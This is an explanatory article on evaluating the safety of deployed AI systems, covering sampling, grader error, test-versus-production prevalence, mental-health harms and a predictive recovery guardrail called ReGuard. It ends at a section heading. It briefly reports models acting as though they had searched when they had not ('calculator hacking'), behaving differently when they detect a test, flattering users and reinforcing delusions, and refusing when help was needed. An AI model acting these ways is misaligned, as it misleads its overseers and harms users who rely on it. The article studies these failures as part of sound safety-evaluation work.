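# Evaluating the safety of deployed AI outputs: unfolding events, user feedback and rare catastrophes

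## What it means to evaluate a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is one that people outside the laboratory use, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant, or an agent that edits files or buys things online. Evaluating its safety means estimating how often its outputs lead to harm and how severe that harm is. An output is anything a model produces that a user reads or a machine carries out, such as a reply, a piece of advice or a command to another program (a tool call). A query is the input the model responds to, together with any earlier conversation. Developers do much of their evaluation before release, on queries they have chosen, and use the results to infer how the system will behave on queries nobody has sent yet.

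Many people now depend on that inference. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) noted that about 90 million people fly each week under an elaborate regime of certified parts and trained pilots, and that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its release. They asked what was protecting those users. OpenAI now has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Software also sends queries automatically. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that its programming interfaces were processing more than 15 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) a minute. The real conversations and tasks that a released system handles are usually called production traffic.

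### Why one query can get different outputs

A language model does not keep a stored answer for each query. It takes in the query as a string of tokens and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. The software around the model turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. This procedure is sampling. If z_i is the score of token i, the usual conversion is

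p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. A low temperature piles nearly all the probability onto the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the query and the tokens already drawn.

A model can give an enormous number of possible outputs to the same query, each with its own probability, and some of them may be harmful. A tester therefore can't establish that the model handles a query safely by inspecting one output. Suppose that a model answers a request for dangerous instructions by opening with a refusal 99.9% of the time and with compliance the other 0.1%, and that it always continues as it began. A tester who makes no mistakes but sends the request only ten times has a 99% chance of seeing ten refusals (0.999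 to the tenth power). If 100,000 users send the same request to the same model, about 100 of them will get the instructions.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness in a model's output for a fixed prompt. This doesn't help much in practice, because small changes in wording also change the scores, and users word the same question differently.

### An ordinary safety test, step by step

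Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations based on the company's own practice, distinguishes safety evaluations from capability tests, which measure what a model can do. A safety evaluation measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, that is, whether its response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. Some of the test queries ask outright for something harmful, while others are innocent but risky, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. A developer might use queries of the innocent kind to find out whether a new model gives dangerous advice about doses.

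The developer must first decide what counts as a failure. A model that refused every medical question would never recommend a fatal dose, but it would also be useless to a parent with a feverish child. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for outside researchers who study how AI affects its users, recommends counting both harmful compliance and needless refusal as failures. It also recommends including cases of differing severity, so that one average does not lump a slightly careless answer together with a lethal one.

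Developers next need a set of queries. The same guidance suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple tests, in which the model answers a single message, and at least 100 for longer conversations. Developers write the queries by hand, generate them with another model or take them from past conversations, and several public collections exist. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) combined five of these collections in *HELM Safety*, a standard test covering six kinds of risk from violence to deception, and ran 24 prominent models through it. They did so because each developer had been reporting its own narrow selection of tests. They noted that by March 2024, evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Agreement on method is still at an early stage. A network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first joint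 guidance document only in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

The developer then samples outputs, say ten for each of 1,000 dosing questions. Repeated sampling averages out random variation in the answers to each question, but it adds no new situations. The developer therefore learns less about how the system answers the public's questions than it would from one output for each of 10,000 questions.

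A grader then labels each output as a failure or not. The grader may be a person but, at this volume, is often another model working from written criteria. Graders make mistakes, and when failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber the real failures. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 outputs are dangerous, a failure rate of 0.4%. A grader that catches all 40 but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless outputs will report about 140 failures, of which about 100 are false alarms. Anthropic therefore advises evaluators to check graders against human experts' labels, publish the rate of agreement and consider grading with a different model from the one being tested.

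Finally, the developer compares the failure rate with a limit set in advance, or with the previous model's rate, and uses the result to decide whether to release the model, which safeguards to release with it and what further safety training it needs. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

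In addition to testing before release, many systems use an output classifier, a program (often a smaller model) that scores each output for harmfulness while the system is in use. If the score passes a threshold, the system withholds the text and shows a refusal instead. Anthropic lists real-time enforcement among the protections for its Claude models, along with usage policies, training and testing.

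Any threshold the operator chooses will block some harmless conversations or miss some harmful ones. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of this trade-off, although its method marks conversations for review and does not block them. Claude assessed each of its own conversations just after responding. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of conversations, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. That is a good result for choosing what to review, but a blocking classifier with the same error rate would interrupt ten million conversations a week on a service with a billion harmless ones. The operator would have to raise the threshold, which would let more harmful text through.

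### What the test takes for granted

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) points out that safety evaluations are experiments, and that an experiment measures something particular under particular conditions. It gives the example of a model that can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols. This result is evidence that the model can find planted errors, but we would need further evidence to know whether it could help somebody rescue a failed experiment. Similarly, the dosing test measured how often one grader objected to one model's outputs on 1,000 chosen questions, but the developer wants to know about harm to the public. Inferring that harm from the grader's objections takes several assumptions, and each is less likely to hold in deployment.

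One assumption is that a grader can judge outputs one at a time, by reading them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, used model graders in roughly this way, with each labelling only the last reply in a conversation. Relying on an output classifier involves the same assumption if it scores a text by its content alone. But an output enters a situation that is already unfolding, and the harm may come several steps later. Bajcsy and Fisac imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. The chatbot recommends heating it in a bowl in the microwave, and the child uses a metal bowl. A grader would have little reason to object to the recommendation, yet specifying a microwave-safe bowl would have prevented the accident. Control engineers who work on aircraft and cars are used to judging actions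 by where they lead, and in particular by whether they keep the system inside its safe set, the states from which some course of action can still avoid disaster permanently.

Another assumption is that the test queries resemble the real ones. What matters to the public is prevalence, the share of outputs, conversations or users in which a behaviour occurs. Write h(x) for the chance that one sampled output to query x is harmful, P(x) for the share of production traffic that query x makes up, and Q(x) for its share of the test. Then

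prevalence in use = Σ P(x) h(x)

failure rate in the test = Σ Q(x) h(x)

The two are guaranteed to agree only when P and Q match, and developers often make P and Q differ on purpose. Williams and colleagues describe current practice as a mixture of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts, selected because they are difficult, adversarial or high-stakes. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses but a poor way to estimate prevalence, and it can even give the wrong answer about whether prevalence has risen or fallen.

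In an invented example, a test consists entirely of adversarial queries, which make up one in 10,000 queries in real use. The old model fails on 2% of adversarial queries and one in 100,000 ordinary ones. The new model fails on 1% of adversarial queries and three in 100,000 ordinary ones.

| | Failure rate in the test | Harmful outputs per million in use |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 12 |
| New model | 1% | 31 |

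The new model is twice as safe on the test but does harm more than two and a half times as often in use, because ordinary queries are so numerous that a small change in how the model handles them outweighs everything else. Something like this seems to happen with real models. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of forbidden content whose prevalence had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive OpenAI models. A test built from prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

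A distribution shift is a difference between the situations tested and those met in use. It can arise after release even if the developer started with a perfect sample of real queries, because new tools, world events and the seasons change what people ask. A stranger form occurs when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, so h itself changes between testing and use.

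The system can also cause the shift. Suppose a user describes a risky investment, gets an encouraging reply and gives it a thumbs-up. The user then takes the purchase for granted and asks how much to borrow. If the developer trains on the thumbs-up, the next version of the model will be a little more encouraging to every user. Bajcsy and Fisac describe this as a feedback loop in which the model's outputs change the people whose responses later shape its outputs. A fixed list of queries, however carefully the developer chose them, contains none of the queries that this model would have led its users to send.

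The remaining assumption is that the failures that matter are common enough to turn up in a test. Even some fairly ordinary failures are too rare for that. Williams and colleagues tracked what they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. They found 35.2 cases per 100,000 outputs in GPT-5.4's production traffic, or about one in 2,800. A test of 1,000 outputs from that traffic would miss it about 70% of the time. Calculator hacking is a nuisance, so discovering it late does little harm. A catastrophic failure could do serious harm before anyone discovered it, even if it occurred only once in ten million conversations. A developer who examined a million conversations, far more than an ordinary test contains, would have about one chance in ten of seeing such a failure. If each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users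 had one conversation a week, it would happen about 120 times a week.

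## Outputs given when events are already under way

With the example of the metal bowl in the microwave, Bajcsy and Fisac illustrate a general claim, that an output's safety depends on the situation in which the system gives it and on what happens afterwards. Their argument has four premises:

1. A user and an AI system influence each other over time. Each output can change the world or the user's state of mind, and the user's response changes what the system produces next.
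2. An output that does no immediate harm can lead to a situation in which nobody can prevent harm any longer.
3. What follows an output depends partly on the user, whose beliefs and intentions the system cannot observe.
4. People have some critical needs, such as avoiding serious injury or financial ruin, and a violation of these may be impossible to repair.

If all this is true, an evaluator has to ask whether the system could still protect the user's critical needs after giving the output, however the user might plausibly respond.

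Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish needs from values. An AI system should serve a person's values as well as it can, trading one off against another, but it must meet the person's needs without exception. Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as "the continued satisfaction of the human's critical needs at all times", so a financial assistant that bankrupted its user would be unsafe however much money it had made them beforehand. In a mathematical version of the problem, values are part of the quantity the system maximises, and needs are constraints on how it may do so.

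The premise about delayed harm is uncontroversial for cars and aircraft. It applies less to ordinary conversation, where a user can usually ignore a bad answer, ask again or check elsewhere. For most queries, a grader who reads the text and an evaluator who traces its consequences will probably agree. They are more likely to disagree when the user is already in danger or about to do something irreversible.

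Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* describes a test in which a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York. OpenAI's GPT-4o expressed sympathy about the job and named three bridges, a list that would have been a good answer for a tourist.

Test results can also depend heavily on where in a conversation the model starts. In December 2025, Anthropic reported a test built from real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, which older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Newer models had to pick up these conversations in the middle. Anthropic compared this to "steering a ship that's already moving", because a model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.5, 91% of the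 time. On single messages that involved clear risk, with no earlier conversation, the same models had scored 97.2% and 98.6%. A developer who ran only the single-message test would have seen a gap of 1.4 percentage points between two models that were 55 points apart in mid-conversation. The two tests used different queries, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference, but it probably explains much of it.

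### Failure set, safe set and safety value

Control engineers have a standard way to make this kind of judgement precise. They use a state, z, to represent everything relevant about the situation at one moment. For a car, z might be its speed and its distance from an obstacle. For a chatbot, Bajcsy and Fisac use the model's internal representation of the conversation, since the system has no direct access to the user's mind.

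The failure set F contains the unacceptable states. A margin function ℓ(z) measures how far a state is from failure, and is negative inside F and zero or positive elsewhere. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of a shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. If the user needs $2,000 a month and has $2,600, the margin is $600. They define failure by the bank balance, so the wording of the assistant's outputs doesn't affect the margin.

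A policy π is a rule that picks an output in every state. The safety value function is then

V(z) = max_π min_{t ≥ 0} ℓ(z_t)

where z_t is the state t steps after z. To compute it, take one policy, follow it from z for as long as the system runs, and write down the smallest margin it ever reaches. This is the inner minimum. Do the same for every other policy and keep the largest of these numbers. V(z) is therefore the margin at the system's closest approach to failure if it does everything it can to stay away. The safe set is the set of states with V(z) ≥ 0.

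A state can have a comfortable margin and still lie outside the safe set, so an evaluator who checks only the current margin can miss the danger. Suppose the user with $2,600 has a subscription that will take $700 tomorrow, has no money coming in, and is too late to cancel. Today's margin is $600, but the value is −$100, because no policy can keep the balance from falling to $1,900.

Bajcsy and Fisac's own formula also includes the user:

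V(z) = max_π min_h min_{t ≥ 0} ℓ(z_t)

Here h ranges over the ways the user might behave, and the second minimum picks the worst of them. A state is safe only if some policy works against every one of these behaviours. Engineers use the same method when they design aircraft to avoid collisions. They assume limits on how hard the other aircraft can turn or accelerate, and plan for the worst it could do within those limits.

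To compute the value, both papers rewrite it one step at a time, as the smaller of the current or next margin and the value of the state that follows. When the next state is uncertain, they average its possible values. This average can be acceptable even when one of the possible outcomes is disastrous. Suppose a purchase has a 95% chance of leaving a value of $600 and a 5% chance of leaving −$1,000. The average is $520, so the purchase would pass, although it ruins one user in twenty. An evaluator who cares about ruin should also set a limit on its probability, or apply the test to the worst outcome.

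### A braking car

A car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration:

30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres

If the margin is the distance to the obstacle, the value is that distance minus 75 metres. With the obstacle 100 metres away, the value is 25 metres. The car covers 25 metres in 0.83 seconds, so the driver, or an AI assistant advising the driver, can wait that long before braking. With the obstacle 70 metres away, the value is −5 metres, which means the car has not hit the obstacle yet but can no longer stop in time.

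The speed at impact after braking over a distance d is √(30² − 2 × 6 × d). When d is 70 metres, the speed is about 7.7 metres per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Brake at once | Brake after one second | Never brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | stops 25 m short | hits at 7.7 m/s | hits at 30 m/s |
| 70 m | hits at 7.7 m/s | hits at 20.5 m/s | hits at 30 m/s |

Advice that would prevent a crash if an assistant gave it on time can fail to prevent it if given one second late. A grader who read a transcript without timings would mark the advice as correct in both cases.

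The second row also shows the weakness of a yes-or-no verdict. From 70 metres every policy ends in a collision, so a test of whether the car enters the failure set gives the same result for braking as for driving on. But braking at once cuts the impact speed from 30 metres per second to 7.7, which leaves the car with one fifteenth of its original energy, and its passengers may well escape serious injury. Engineers can account for severity by changing what the margin measures below zero. If it records the speed of impact as a negative number, braking at once scores −7.7 and driving on scores −30. The value function then still identifies the best action when a good outcome is no longer possible.

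### When refusal does harm

Suppose a safety check blocks any output that would be followed by a crash. At 70 metres it would block everything the assistant could produce, including the instruction to brake, and the car would hit the obstacle at full speed. Pandya and colleagues make the same criticism of current safeguards, which mostly respond to danger by refusing. An AI agent can cause an accident by refusing to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle at high speed.

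Refusing has consequences, so an evaluator should assess a refusal like any other output. A refusal is safe if the situation will stay safe without the system's help, which is usually true when somebody asks for instructions to build a weapon. But if a parent writes that a toddler has just swallowed an unknown number of tablets, a chatbot that declines to discuss medicine leaves the parent to search elsewhere while the drug takes effect, when it could have told them to call the emergency services. For an agent, stopping halfway can be worse than never starting. For example, an agent that cancels a user's old insurance policy and then refuses to buy the new one leaves the user uninsured.

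Refusal still has advantages, since it is simple and predictable and does not rely on a forecast. Pandya and colleagues built a safeguard that replaces a dangerous output with a recovery action, but a system that acts on a mistaken forecast can itself cause harm. For example, a car may swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hit something else.

### Defining failure in open-ended conversation

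An obvious objection to applying this mathematics to chatbots is that, while everybody agrees on what a collision is, nobody could write down the failure set for open-ended conversation. The possible harms are too varied to list, and a remark that one user laughs off may badly hurt another.

Bajcsy and Fisac reply that designers don't need to write the whole set by hand, and they describe four sources of information about it. Designers can set explicit rules for needs that everyone shares. The model can apply common sense to needs so obvious that nobody states them, such as not getting electrocuted. Users can state their own needs, for example by mentioning a severe allergy. The system can also infer a need that a user has never mentioned, for example if a certain topic always causes them distress.

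As evidence for common sense, they gave GPT-4 a conversation in which a child whose parents were out followed a chatbot's instructions for microwaving popcorn. They asked whether the user might have come to harm, and GPT-4 pointed out that the bowl or plate might not be microwave-safe, that the cover could trap steam, and that four minutes might be too long. They rightly call this evidence anecdotal, but models have improved so much since then that recognising everyday hazards is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

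A harder problem is that GPT-4's list could be extended, because almost any cooking advice can lead to injury if the user behaves badly enough. A system that guarded against every conceivable behaviour would have an empty safe set and could give no useful advice. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore let designers leave out some behaviours, such as a user knowingly doing something dangerous. The safety judgement then depends on a model of the user and will be unreliable if that model is poor.

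An AI system can also cause harm that it cannot detect. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish the true failure set from the one that the system infers, and their guarantee covers only the inferred one. They give the example of a chatbot that produces a racist remark and has no way to see its effect on the user. Such a system could satisfy the mathematical condition and still hurt people.

According to epocrates, the share of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations that counts as being about mental health depends almost entirely on the definition. It was 0.21% under a conservative definition, which required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem.

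The objection rules out a complete failure set, but it is much weaker against a partial one. People largely agree that death, serious injury and the loss of one's savings are failures. A system that reliably avoided them would be worth having, just as a collision-avoidance system is worth having even though it doesn't prevent rude driving. Harms that come in degrees, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, fit the scheme less well because any boundary between acceptable and unacceptable would be partly arbitrary.

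### The baseline problem

The value function describes what the best policy could still achieve from a given state. An evaluator needs a different measure to find out how much of an actual outcome an output caused. At 70 metres, even an assistant that gives perfect advice will have a collision on its record. Similarly, if a user comes to a chatbot in the middle of a mental health crisis, any later harm or recovery might have happened anyway.

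The effect of an output y given in state z is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(harm | z, y) − P(harm | z, b)

where b is the baseline, meaning whatever would have happened in place of y. A positive result means that the output made harm more likely. Each user gets only one reply at a given moment, so nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person.

Comparing people who confide in chatbots with people who don't does not solve this problem, because the two groups differ from the start. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support or other help with mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, the figure was almost half. Suppose that one user in ten is severely distressed, and that 50% of these users and 30% of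 the others seek support from a chatbot. Severely distressed people would make up about 16% of those who seek support and 7% of those who don't. The first group would have roughly twice the rate of crises even if the chatbot had no effect.

Individual cases are no easier to interpret. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents had noticed anxiety and sleeplessness in the autumn of 2024, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word "depression". Without the chatbot, she might have told one of those people or nobody, and the chatbot's part in what happened depends on which she would have done.

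Clinical records have the same limitation. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for cases in which chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms. They found 28. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new symptoms in previously healthy people in three. These causal judgements rest on doctors' notes, which cannot show how the illness would have developed without the chatbot. Of the 28 interactions, 24 appeared in the records after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model with a documented tendency to flatter users. But more than half of the study period came after that date, and ChatGPT's audience grew about eightfold between late 2023 and October 2025. Bergson and colleagues warn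 that their design cannot establish causation.

The rest of the literature does not settle the matter. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review from June 2026, concluded that no reported case had established that a chatbot caused a delusion. This is a reason for uncertainty but should give little reassurance, because case reports would look much as they do now if chatbots did cause such illnesses.

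### What OpenAI's prevalence figures measure

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's chief executive. At that size, the two percentages equal about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

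The estimates count people who show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, whatever caused it. They count a man who had made suicidal plans before he opened the app in the same way as one whose plans the chatbot had encouraged. A headline such as Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* could therefore mislead readers into thinking that ChatGPT had caused all this distress.

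The 0.15% figure cannot serve as a measure of harm, because it can rise when ChatGPT's replies improve and fall when they get worse. If ChatGPT gave ideal replies from tomorrow, people with suicidal plans would still come to it, and the figure would hardly change that week. If users then came to trust it and spoke more openly, the figure would rise, even though ChatGPT was doing more good. If ChatGPT instead refused to discuss suicide at all, some of these users would leave and the figure would fall, though the people who left might be worse off.

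The estimates are still useful because they show roughly how many conversations begin in, or drift into, the states where a bad reply could do the most damage. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change substantially as its methods improved, that the categories overlap, and that detecting such rare signs inevitably produces false alarms.

A year later, in October 2026, Bergson and colleagues wrote that their result, 28 patients out of 215,712 or 0.013%, "converges with" OpenAI's. The resemblance is probably a coincidence. They counted patients with worsening symptoms documented by doctors during a period of more than three years, and divided by everyone who had received mental health care at one medical centre. OpenAI counted users and messages with possible signs of illness in a single week. If the same percentages applied to OpenAI's audience now that it has grown to 1.2 billion, they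 would correspond to about 840,000 and 1.8 million people a week, but the percentages may well have changed.

### Choosing a baseline

To estimate harm, an evaluator has to decide what to compare the system's replies with. The main options are no reply, the previous model's reply and the best reply available, and they can lead to conflicting estimates. In an invented example, 100,000 users arrive in the same kind of crisis, and 5,500 of them suffer serious harm after a new model replies.

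| Baseline | Users harmed under the baseline | Users harmed under the new model, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 5,000 | 500 more |
| Previous model | 6,000 | 500 fewer |
| Best available reply | 3,000 | 2,500 more |

The developer could truthfully announce that the new model prevents 500 cases of harm, and a critic could truthfully reply that these users would be better off if the chatbot had never answered. The developer's comparison is the right one for deciding whether to replace the old model, and the critic's for deciding whether the chatbot should handle these conversations at all.

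Developers mostly compare a new model with the previous one, because they can put the same queries to both. Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, made this kind of comparison on a large scale in August 2026. It created 157 simulated users, many of them in a mental health crisis, and had them talk to 77 variants of leading models in more than 50,000 conversations. It used automated judges to look for 14 kinds of behaviour that it had defined with clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in between 2% and 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model. For a group of older models that included GPT-4o, the range was 69% to 82%. Every model faced the same simulated users, so differences between users cannot explain the improvement. The test cannot show how many real people came to less harm as a result, because nothing happens to simulated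 users outside the conversation.

Even with the previous model as the baseline, the size of an improvement depends on how the comparison is made. OpenAI reported three comparisons for conversations about severe mental health symptoms. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. In production traffic, the rate of responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards was 65% lower than for the version of GPT-5 released that August. On a test of difficult conversations, the share of responses that met those standards rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%. The comparisons differ in their queries, their graders and in one case the older model. All three measure the quality of replies, not what happened to the users. Raicu also quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research projects at OpenAI, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish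 analyses that reflect well on them.

The seemingly most natural baseline for harm, no reply, is ambiguous. For the car, it means that nobody brakes. But a person who gets no answer from a chatbot might call a friend, try another chatbot, use a search engine or do nothing, and the outcomes could be very different. The realistic baseline is a mixture of these in unknown proportions, and a developer could not ethically measure them by ignoring a random half of the users who say they are suicidal.

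Of the possible baselines, the best available reply is closest to the value function, because both are defined by the best policy. It separates harm that the system could have prevented from harm that it could not. From 70 metres, an assistant that brakes at once has an impact speed of 7.7 metres per second and a shortfall of zero, while one that drives on has a shortfall of 22.3 metres per second. In conversation, though, someone has to judge which reply is best, and experts disagree. When clinicians rated replies for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

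An evaluator must also avoid judging with hindsight. The standard is the best reply the system could have given with the information it had. A chatbot asked about heating food cannot predict that the child will reach for a metal bowl, but its reply can account for the fact that some bowls are metal.

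## Guardrails that predict consequences and choose a recovery

Control engineers apply the safety value function to a running system through a safety filter, a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any that would make failure unavoidable. In October 2025, Pandya and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. Their predictive guardrail runs outside the model, evaluates each output by its expected consequences and can substitute a safer one.

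### The parts of a safety filter

A safety filter has three parts. The monitor scores a proposed action by how close to failure the situation will come if the system takes that action and then does everything it can to stay safe. The fallback policy supplies a recovery action. The intervention rule decides whether the system's own action or the fallback's goes ahead. The usual rule is

carry out action a if Q(z, a) > 0; otherwise carry out the fallback's action

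where z is the state and Q(z, a) is the monitor's score. Q is the value function with the first action already chosen. If the user with $2,600 who must keep $2,000 has no other income or bills, a $300 purchase scores $300 and goes ahead. A $900 purchase scores −$300, so the filter replaces it.

Engineers call this rule least restrictive because the filter intervenes only at the last moment when the fallback can still succeed. This leaves no room for error, so a cautious operator would set the threshold somewhat above zero.

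Most guardrails for language models have only a monitor, but some newer ones let the agent try again. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, the guardrail returns a blocked action with a short explanation, and the agent proposes another. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which the agent either refuses the task or revises its tool call for a second check. Both designs rely for recovery on the same model that proposed the dangerous action, whereas a safety filter uses a policy trained to recover from dangerous situations.

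### How ReGuard learns

Pandya and colleagues trained their guardrail, ReGuard (short for "recovery guardrail"), by trial and error in a simulator, starting from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The simulator returns the new margin after each action.

Training each score to equal the smaller of the next margin and the best score available afterwards can leave wrong scores uncorrected, because wrong scores can also satisfy this equation. Suppose that every state has a margin of 100 but the guardrail starts with a score of −5 everywhere. The smaller of 100 and −5 is −5, so the equation already holds and training never corrects the scores, even though every state is safe.

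Pandya and colleagues therefore use a time-discounted version:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), max_a′ Q(z′, a′)}

Here s′ is the state of the world after the action, ℓ(s′) is its margin, z′ is the guardrail's representation of it, and a′ ranges over the possible next actions. The discount factor γ is 0.99. The score of −5 now becomes 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (−5) = −3.95, and each further update removes 1% of the remaining error, so the score approaches 100. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction because it brings any two sets of scores closer together. Only one set can therefore satisfy the equation, and repeated updates lead to it. This convergence is guaranteed only if the computer stores every score separately, whereas a neural network approximates the scores.

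Discounting also makes distant failures count for less. Suppose a failure with a margin of −5 is already unavoidable, but the margin will stay at 20 until then. The true value is −5 throughout, but the discounted score n steps before the final step is 20 − 25 × 0.99ⁿ, which turns positive at 23 steps. A monitor with a threshold of zero would then classify the situation as safe even though failure is unavoidable. This hardly matters in a task with five moves, but an agent that works for hundreds of steps would need a γ closer to 1, which slows learning.

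A language model already computes a score for each possible next token. Training turns these scores into predictions of what each action will lead to. If the token "A" stands for "steer right", its score becomes a prediction of how close the car will come to failure after steering right. The monitor checks the sign of the score, and the fallback chooses the action whose token has the highest score.

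Pandya and colleagues train the monitor and fallback together because whether a situation is recoverable depends on the fallback's skill. If a monitor is designed for an expert driver, it will hand over control too late for a mediocre one.

Training a model to produce longer outputs is harder. It has 128,256 tokens to choose from, and if it learns only to maximise safety, it easily starts producing gibberish. Developers usually prevent this by penalising departures from the original model, but here the penalty would shift the safety scores, so zero would no longer mark the boundary between safe and unsafe. Pandya and colleagues instead restrict ReGuard to the tokens to which the original model assigns the highest probabilities. When ReGuard writes sentences, they also add its safety scores to the original model's scores.

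Training for the driving experiment took 66 hours on one consumer graphics card. ReGuard doesn't need access to the weights of the model it protects, so an operator can use the same guardrail with different models.

### Simulated driving

In the first experiment, a car with no brakes moves at a constant 10 metres per second along a road with two round obstacles. Every half second, the driver reads a text description of the distances and angles and picks left, right or straight ahead. A run fails if the car hits an obstacle or leaves the road.

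Pandya and colleagues first had each guardrail control the car the whole way. As an upper bound on performance, they trained a guardrail that received the car's exact position and heading instead of text.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with full knowledge of the state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Small model trained to copy that guardrail | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
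| Small model trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The comparison with GPT-5 overstates ReGuard's advantage. ReGuard had trained for 400,000 rounds on a course whose obstacles never moved, while GPT-5 had no practice and almost no time to reason. A newer model that could reason before steering would probably do much better. The comparison among the three small models is more informative because they all started from the same Llama model. They learned to drive well from simulated outcomes or an expert's choices, but much less well from another language model's judgments about which actions were safe.

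ReGuard's monitor performed less well than its driving. It recognised 56% of unsafe actions, which Pandya and colleagues report as the true negative rate because they count "safe" as the positive answer. The monitor approved the other 44%, although ReGuard's fallback then failed to prevent a failure. It did approve 99% of the actions from which the fallback recovered. GPT-5 had the opposite problem, recognising 92% of unsafe actions but approving only 2% of safe ones.

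The monitor's judgements also agreed almost perfectly with those of the guardrail that knew the full state. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its fallback's ability to recover. The monitor is roughly right about what an expert driver could do, but the fallback does not drive quite that well. Joint training was meant to prevent this mismatch and only partly succeeded.

### Why a one-step check comes too late

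Many guardrails for agents ask only whether the next action will cause harm immediately. The driving task shows what can go wrong. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres. Suppose it is heading for the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 10 metres. To get past, it must begin its turn at least

√(22² − 12²) − 10 = 8.4 metres

from the obstacle's edge. It travels 5 metres between decisions.

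| Distance to the edge | Distance after driving straight on | One-step check | Monitor that looks further ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 7 m | allows it | blocks it, and the car can still turn away |
| 7 m | 2 m | allows it | blocks it, but too late |
| 2 m | collision | blocks it, but too late | blocks it, but too late |

At 12 metres, driving straight on for another half second causes no collision in that time but makes a later one inevitable. The one-step check does not reject this action until 2 metres, when steering can no longer prevent the collision. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) makes the same criticism of guardrails that assess a language model's risk one step at a time.

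Pandya and colleagues tested this by building a one-step classifier modelled on LlamaGuard, Meta's filter for harmful text. They trained it on 200,000 examples to predict whether the car's next state would be a failure. They then combined each guardrail with three Llama models of different sizes and had it intervene only when it detected danger. ReGuard produced the highest success rate with all three models.

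The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but its success rate was no higher than without any guardrail. Its only response to danger was to stop, which ended the simulation before the car could crash, so the run counted as neither a success nor a failure. On a real road, the car would have kept moving. Pandya and colleagues write that the classifier gets to "cheat" in this way.

They also gave the classifier a fallback, the small model that had reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it drove the whole way. The success rate still did not improve much, because the classifier handed over control when there was little left to do.

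### A shopper and an adviser

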